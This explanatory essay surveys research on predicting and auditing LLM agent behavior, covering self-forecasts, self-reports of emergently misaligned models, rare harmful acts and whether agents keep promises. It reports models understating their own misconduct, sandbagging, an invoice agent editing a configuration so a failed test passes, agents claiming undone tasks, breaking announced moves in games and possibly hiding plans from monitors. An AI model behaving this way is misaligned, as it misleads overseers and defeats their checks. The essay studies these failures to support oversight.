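Supervisors often can't tell at the time whether a departure is a mistake. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a game where players have secret roles. It compares each agent's vote with the vote its beliefs would suggest, and sorts the differences into harmful deviations, justified overrides based on other information, and strategic deviations meant to mislead opponents. The harmful ones are easiest to recognize after the game ends. During a live run, a supervisor has to rely on visible evidence, such as whether a new result came just before the departure and whether the agent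 revised its plan before acting.

The failed test gave the invoice agent a good reason to replan. If it had added the configuration edit to its plan before making it, the company could have reviewed that one change and ignored the second test run. The company should also keep a copy of the original plan, because many small revisions can add up to a large change that nobody approved.

### Asking a model before release

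Asking a model what it would do in a hypothetical situation takes one query, while testing its behavior as an agent can take several runs of dozens of steps each. A developer can also ask about situations that nobody has built a test for, or ask the model where it might break a rule and then test those cases first. Answers used to choose tests don't have to be very accurate, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test.

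A false denial can do much more harm if it leads the developer to skip a test. Models tend to understate their own misconduct, and Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's answer of "I would not" should not count as reassurance.

Some evidence from models with emergent misalignment is more favorable to asking models about themselves. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, including some before this training, some after it, and some later retrained to behave well. The models' scores for harmful intentions correlated at 0.90 with how harmful their answers were, and at 0.89 with how harmful they judged themselves to be.

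Some individual models can describe themselves badly even when the correlation across many models is strong. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of one Qwen model on different kinds of bad examples. They asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one, and separately had it answer 350 questions ten times each.

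| Training examples | Said it was like the misaligned system | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

A developer who relied on this question would have cleared the last three versions. The insecure-code version, when shown one of its own answers next to an invented alternative, recognized 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones. Other questions revealed some of the misalignment. On a combined self-assessment score, where 1 means fully misaligned, these three versions scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that testing a model's behavior directly is more reliable than asking the model about it.

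Models trained on bad examples differ from the models companies normally release, but a developer who asks questions to find a hidden problem is looking for exceptions like these.

A wrong denial can come from ignorance or from deliberate misreporting. Weckauff and colleagues' results can be explained without deception, because the training may have changed how the models behave without changing how they describe themselves. Blandfort and Pawar varied the models' incentives to answer truthfully but could not fully separate the two explanations. The difference matters to a developer because showing a model the exact test questions may help if the denial comes from ignorance, but not if it is deliberate. A model that misreports deliberately could also be accurate about everything except the behavior it misreports, so its record on other questions would be misleading.

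### Rare harmful acts

Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one run out of 100,000. In 1,000 test runs, the chance of seeing this even once is about 1%. In ten million runs after release, it would happen about 100 times.

If an agent does this act once in 100,000 runs, always forecasting a zero chance gives it a Brier score of 0.00001. Forecasting the exact rate improves that score by only one ten-billionth, so a good average score can't show whether the agent's forecasts account for the risk. If a question asks how many times out of 100 the agent would do it, any whole-number answer above zero is at least a thousand times too high.

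Behavioral tests can also miss rare acts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful actions in 480 samples in the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could produce many failures.

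Developers can estimate some of these risks without asking the model about itself. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a model was to give a harmful output to each test query, even if it usually refused. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful output when $n$ queries are each answered once is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

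Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could estimate it for a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and it depends on the ten highest probabilities in the test.

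Another approach uses a version of the model altered to misbehave more often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sample from such a version and correct for the alteration. If the altered version produces a certain harmful output 1,000 times as often as the original model, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The second paper reports many cases in which a supposedly safe model's harmful outputs were rare but would still occur at the scale of a public release.

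### Other sources of prediction

Another model can often make the same forecast at least as well as the agent itself, as Claude Sonnet 4 did using other models' records. An outside forecaster can also watch a run without adding to its history. But different models can make the same mistakes, as they did in Kaddour and colleagues' study, so adding forecasters doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

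In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the measured behavior of similar models was on average a better guide to a model's behavior than its own forecasts, but not where models differed most, such as in following the airline's policy. Even a closely related model can be a misleading guide, since Weckauff and colleagues' six harmful models all started from the same ordinary one. Blandfort and Pawar also combined other models' behavior with the model's own forecasts from the exact questions. On each evaluation, the combination did about as well as the better of the two, so the weaker source added little to the stronger one.

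A developer can often measure the new model itself on realistic material. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this using conversations from an earlier model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues remove identifying details, keep the start of each conversation, and have the new model write the next response. They argue that ordinary safety tests cover too few situations and that models can often recognize such tests.

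The method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method becomes less informative as the behavior gets rarer. A single new response also doesn't show where a 60-step run would lead, so a similar test of an agent would have to simulate what its tools return.

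Signals from inside a model don't depend on its self-descriptions. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found separate patterns of internal activity for harmful behavior and for self-assessment in every version. Simple programs trained to recognize these patterns in one version also worked well on others. A developer might therefore detect harmful behavior even when a model describes itself as aligned. But recognizing harmful behavior in an answer is easier than predicting an action dozens of steps ahead. Training can also make an internal signal less reliable, as it did with the token probabilities of Hathidara's agents.

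Asking the agent to forecast its own actions is most useful when other ways of predicting them are unavailable, for example when a task is new and nobody has records of similar runs. A company that has records can test the agent's forecasts and another model's on the same past runs, then choose the forecaster that gives the lower total cost of reviews and missed failures.

### The risks of accurate self-knowledge

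An agent that knows when it will fail can save its user money by declining a task. The same knowledge could also help an agent that someone is misusing or one that pursues harmful goals of its own. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack in which a failed action could lead to detection. An agent that can foresee failure would be more dangerous in such an attack because it could choose when to act.

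An agent can get better at deciding when to act without getting better at forecasting. In Barkan and colleagues' contract game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more just by accepting fewer contracts. A harmful agent could become more cautious in the same way, so measuring only the accuracy of its forecasts would miss part of the risk.

Self-knowledge also matters for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. To reach a target score, the model has to predict which questions it can answer. Barkan and colleagues expect an overconfident model to score well below its target, probably by enough for evaluators to notice.

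They conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits several kinds of risk, but warn that calibration could improve quickly. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. They recommend continuing to measure self-knowledge, including on tasks that test for dangerous abilities. Developers who train agents to forecast their own failures have a particular reason to measure it, because the training could improve the agents' decisions as well as their warnings to people.

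## Can an agent's word about its later actions serve as a commitment?

An agent's promise is safe to rely on mainly when something besides the promise makes the agent likely to keep it, such as software that blocks the forbidden action or a deposit that its operator would lose. The promise alone is weak evidence of what the agent will do. In tests of three models, every run began with a strong assurance that the agent would follow policy, yet the agents broke the policy in about 3% to 6% of runs. Small models also often promise things that their software can't do.

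### What a promise needs

Before the developer goes home relying on the invoice agent's promise, "I will run the tests", she needs grounds for believing that three conditions will hold. The agent must be able to run the tests. The promise must still be in its context window when it finishes the fix, even if a summary has replaced the start of the conversation. And the agent must run the tests even if it finds a reason to skip them, such as learning that they take three hours.

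A forecast needs much less. "There is a 70% chance that I will run the tests" can be perfectly calibrated and still be no use to someone who needs tested code. An agent that always runs tests will also seem to keep its promise, though the promise changed nothing. What a promise adds is the difference

$$\Pr(\text{runs the tests} \mid \text{promised}) - \Pr(\text{runs the tests} \mid \text{did not promise})$$

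Measuring this requires runs with and without the promise.

In speech-act theory, which studies what people do by saying things, a promise is defective if the speaker can't perform the promised act. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes this condition from the philosopher John Searle and combines it with a definition from older research on software agents, in which a commitment specifies who owes an action to whom, what triggers it, when it is due and what would cancel it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an actor makes a commitment only by making it impossible to go back on its word or by ensuring that it would lose something if it did. By that standard, the invoice agent has not committed itself to anything yet, because it would lose nothing by skipping the tests.

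Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still making a decision can also predict it. Isaac Levi held that a person who regards an option as open can't also assign a probability to choosing it. One argument for this view is that someone who can bet on whether she will run the tests can simply run them and collect, so the bets she accepts don't reveal what she expected. Alan Hájek replied that this is a problem with using bets to measure beliefs, and that people often do have a view about what they will decide. On Levi's view, an agent that says "I will run the tests" while deciding can be announcing a decision but can't also be making a forecast, whereas on Hájek's view it can be doing both. In either case, the developer needs to know how often the agent carries out decisions of this kind, which she can learn from its record.

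### Promises the software can't keep

A chatbot that tells a user "I will remind you tomorrow" may be unable to keep the promise because it won't run again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. A correct forecast would give such a promise zero probability of being kept, as anyone who knows the agent's tools can tell immediately.

They gathered 293 requests that invite such promises, such as setting a reminder, watching for an event, or remembering a fact for next time. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered them in five setups. The first setup had no tools, and the second had basic ones such as a clock and a document search. Each of the other three added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling later actions, keeping a memory between conversations, or passing a request to human staff. An automated checker, which relied partly on another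 language model, labeled each reply.

Without tools, and without being told when they would run again, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an impossible promise in 37.2% and claimed to have already done the task in 8.7%. A scheduler lowered the failure rate to 14.8%, while a memory lowered it only to 28.8%. Even with a scheduler, the models failed to schedule the promised reminder for 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

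The 45.9% is probably too high for ordinary use. The checker sometimes misclassified an honest refusal as an empty promise, and correcting for this gives a rate of at least 31.5%. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and the failure rate was higher on these (51.7%) than on real voice-assistant commands (26.2%) or customer-support requests (12.0%). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, mostly because it said it couldn't do what the user wanted. However, it also judged the replies, including its own.

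Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the open models. The table shows how each changed the failure rate, in percentage points, and how much more often models with a scheduler refused requests they could have met.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
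| Also instruct it to call the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Giving the model facts about the software helped only when the model had no way to keep its promise. Rewriting the flagged replies worked best, but the checker that flagged them also graded the new versions, which probably makes this remedy look better than it is. Rewriting also only withdraws the bad promise, so the user learns that no reminder is coming even if the agent could have set one with a scheduler.

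### Assurances that never vary

Testing whether an agent will keep a promise it is able to keep requires giving it a reason to break the promise. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) began each run by asking an agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a multiple-choice decision from one of 12 regulated fields, sometimes adding pressure such as a deadline or a demanding manager, and challenged whatever it chose. Another model rated the agent's opening assurance from 1 to 5 and judged whether its final choice complied with the policy.

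The assurance scored 4 or 5 in all 5,760 runs. In the standard condition, the final choice still broke the policy in 6.2% of runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, 5.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 2.9% with Gemma4-31B. These rates count any wrong final choice, so some of these agents may have misread the policy from the start instead of giving in.

Bayes' rule shows why such an assurance can't identify the runs that will fail:

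$$\Pr(\text{breach} \mid \text{assurance}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{assurance} \mid \text{breach})\,\Pr(\text{breach})}{\Pr(\text{assurance})}$$

If the agent gives the assurance in every run, the probability of an assurance is 1 whether or not a breach follows, so hearing it doesn't change the chance of a breach. For GLM, that chance stays at 6.2%. Suppose instead that in 1,000 runs with 62 breaches, the agent gave a doubtful answer in 31 of the runs with a breach and 50 of the runs without one. The chance of a breach would then be 38% after a doubtful answer and 3.4% after a confident one, so a supervisor would know to watch the 81 runs with doubtful answers.

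The scores varied slightly between 4 and 5. The three models averaged 4.90, 4.94 and 4.98, and those with higher averages complied more, but the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Kang and colleagues suggest that a question about the specific scenario might have drawn more varied answers. They asked for an assurance in every run, so the experiment can't show whether giving one made the agents more likely to comply.

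The study's main question was what happens when a company replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's written persona, memories and rules. The new model then has to keep promises the old one made. Switching between GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points, while switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference. The persona and memories, which described how the agent had resisted pressure, raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2% to 97.1% but had no clear effect on GLM or DeepSeek. So a new model may receive a written record of a promise without becoming more likely to keep the promise.

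### Broken promises in games

Games let researchers give an agent a reason to break its word. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents built on the same model how a previous round had ended, let them apologize to each other, and then had them choose again.

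In one exchange, a Mistral Large 3 agent wrote "Let's cooperate next round", and then both agents defected. In another, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent proposed that both choose option B, which meant cooperating, and its partner proposed option A. The Claude agent then defected by choosing A, while its partner cooperated by choosing B. Each agent did what the other had suggested, so they may have failed to coordinate rather than one betraying the other.

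Some agents also confused the options. In a second experiment, Mistral agents that had cooperated while their partner defected apologized in all 30 trials and said they wanted to rebuild trust. They then defected in all 30, although the partner cooperated in 21. But they had also encouraged both players to choose option A, which was defection, so they did what they had literally proposed but had described it as cooperation. Ufeoshi and colleagues warn that their selected exchanges don't show how common such mismatches are.

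The second experiment also let agents take on penalty points to compensate their partner. After an agent had exploited its partner, GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of 30 trials and cooperated in all 29. Mistral offered it in all 30 and cooperated in 18. Claude pairs reached mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 trials with compensation and 9 of 16 without. Taking on penalty points can signal good intentions, but these agents did so before they acted, and cooperating would not remove the points, so the penalty gave them no further reason to keep their word.

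Two larger studies measured how often agents depart from what they announce. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had supposedly announced in six games, then asked for their actual moves. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. For most models, the written reasoning didn't acknowledge breaking a promise. This is not surprising, because the experimenters had assigned the announcements and the models had never made a promise themselves.

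In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move, and then chose a move. The study covers about 126,000 choices. The table shows the games in which each model broke its word least and most often when it played with copies of itself.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
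|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (shared reward set by the least effort) | 61.9% (someone must volunteer) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (shared reward set by the least effort) | 96.7% (splitting a restaurant bill) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (sharing a fish stock) | 98.6% (avoiding a crowded bar) |

A model's record of keeping promises in one game therefore does not reliably predict whether it will keep them in another. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary coding tasks, because the prompts told agents to maximize their own outcome and that their plan and final choice were private.

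Breaking an announcement didn't always do harm. In the restaurant game, diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish. Llama agents usually announced that they would order it and then chose the cheap one, which left the group better off. But an agent that relied on others' announcements could do badly. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent, apparently because it believed them when they said they would order the cheap dish.

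When Claude and GPT agents played this game together, they at first announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round their announcements had become reliable, because they now announced the expensive dish and kept ordering it.

A nonbinding message can also make behavior steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play repeated two-player games. The players switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, and 18.9% of the time when they could exchange a sentence before each move. But the study didn't measure whether players followed their own messages. The messages also may not have made play more predictable, because most of the reduction came from two models that had switched actions almost every round, and an observer can predict alternation as easily as a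 constant choice.

### Putting something behind the promise

The developer's safest option is to enforce the promise with software instead of relying on the agent's word. If the release software blocks any code without a recorded test pass, the agent can't ship untested code even if it loses track of its promise or would otherwise break it. Like the enforced plans discussed earlier, this makes behavior more predictable but less flexible. The agent can't ship even an urgent fix if the tests themselves are broken.

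When software can't prevent an agent from breaking a commitment, money can cover the resulting loss. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists legal contracts, escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until someone meets the agreed conditions, and smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that transfer money automatically. A smart contract could pay the agent's operator when a test server reports a pass. It can't check conditions that no digital source reports, such as the appearance of a building.

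A penalty deters a breach only if it costs more, on average, than the breach saves. Suppose skipping the tests saves $30 in computing costs and the penalty is $200. The expected penalty is $20 if the developer detects one breach in ten, which is too low, and $100 if she detects half of them, which is enough. The penalty must also fall on someone who responds to it. Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear how reliably language models respond to legal threats or social norms. But the company that operates the agent has money to lose, so it has a reason to make sure the agent runs the tests.

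Reputation is easier to set up, but it requires that others can see what the agent did and recognize the agent later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes giving agents unique identifiers so that each agent's record can be linked to it. Chan and colleagues suggest also linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, because an operator could otherwise abandon an identifier with a bad record and start again under a new one. The results of Kang and colleagues show that a good record can also mislead if the company has since replaced the model.

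Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several such arrangements in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single game with no arrangement, recent models consistently defected. The arrangements that produced the most cooperation were contracts that moved payments between players and mediators that chose moves for players who delegated to them. Repeated play worked much less well when the other players varied. Contracts and mediators can both make cooperation conditional. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains why this helps. If one player is bound to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other player's best choice is to cooperate.

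The ability to bind an agent also has risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that this ability makes threats more believable as well as promises. For example, victims are more likely to pay a ransomware attacker who can guarantee to restore their data. An agent may also bind itself by mistake, which does more harm when the commitment is harder to reverse. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands its user and commits funds to a project the user doesn't support.

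### Choosing promises and giving warning

A good self-forecast can help an agent's operator decide which promises to make, though it can't make the agent keep them. Suppose a customer offers $40 extra for a guarantee that the code will be tested, with a $500 penalty if it isn't. The guarantee is worth offering if the chance of a breach is below 8%. An operator who believes an agent's forecast of 3% expects to gain $25 per promise, but if the true chance is 10%, the operator loses an average of $10 per promise.

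An agent's private plan can also reveal that it is about to break a promise. *When Agents Lie* (Shi and colleagues) found that in the games where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches appeared in the agents' private plans beforehand. A monitor that compared the plan with the announcement could have caught these before the agent acted. But it would have missed most of GPT-5.2's breaches in the game where someone must volunteer, because only 4.5% of those appeared in the plan. Agents might also write less revealing plans if they knew someone was reading them.

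If the invoice agent predicts at step 40 that it won't be able to run the tests, it can tell the developer, who can free it from the promise or make other arrangements. But in the tests by Lin and colleagues described earlier, models mostly did not predict their failures until the last fifth of a run. On a ten-hour job that began at 6 p.m., that would be after 2 a.m., when the developer is probably asleep. She would be safer setting the release software to block the code unless there is a record of the tests. Then, if the agent warns her late or not at all, the software delays the release instead of letting untested code through.
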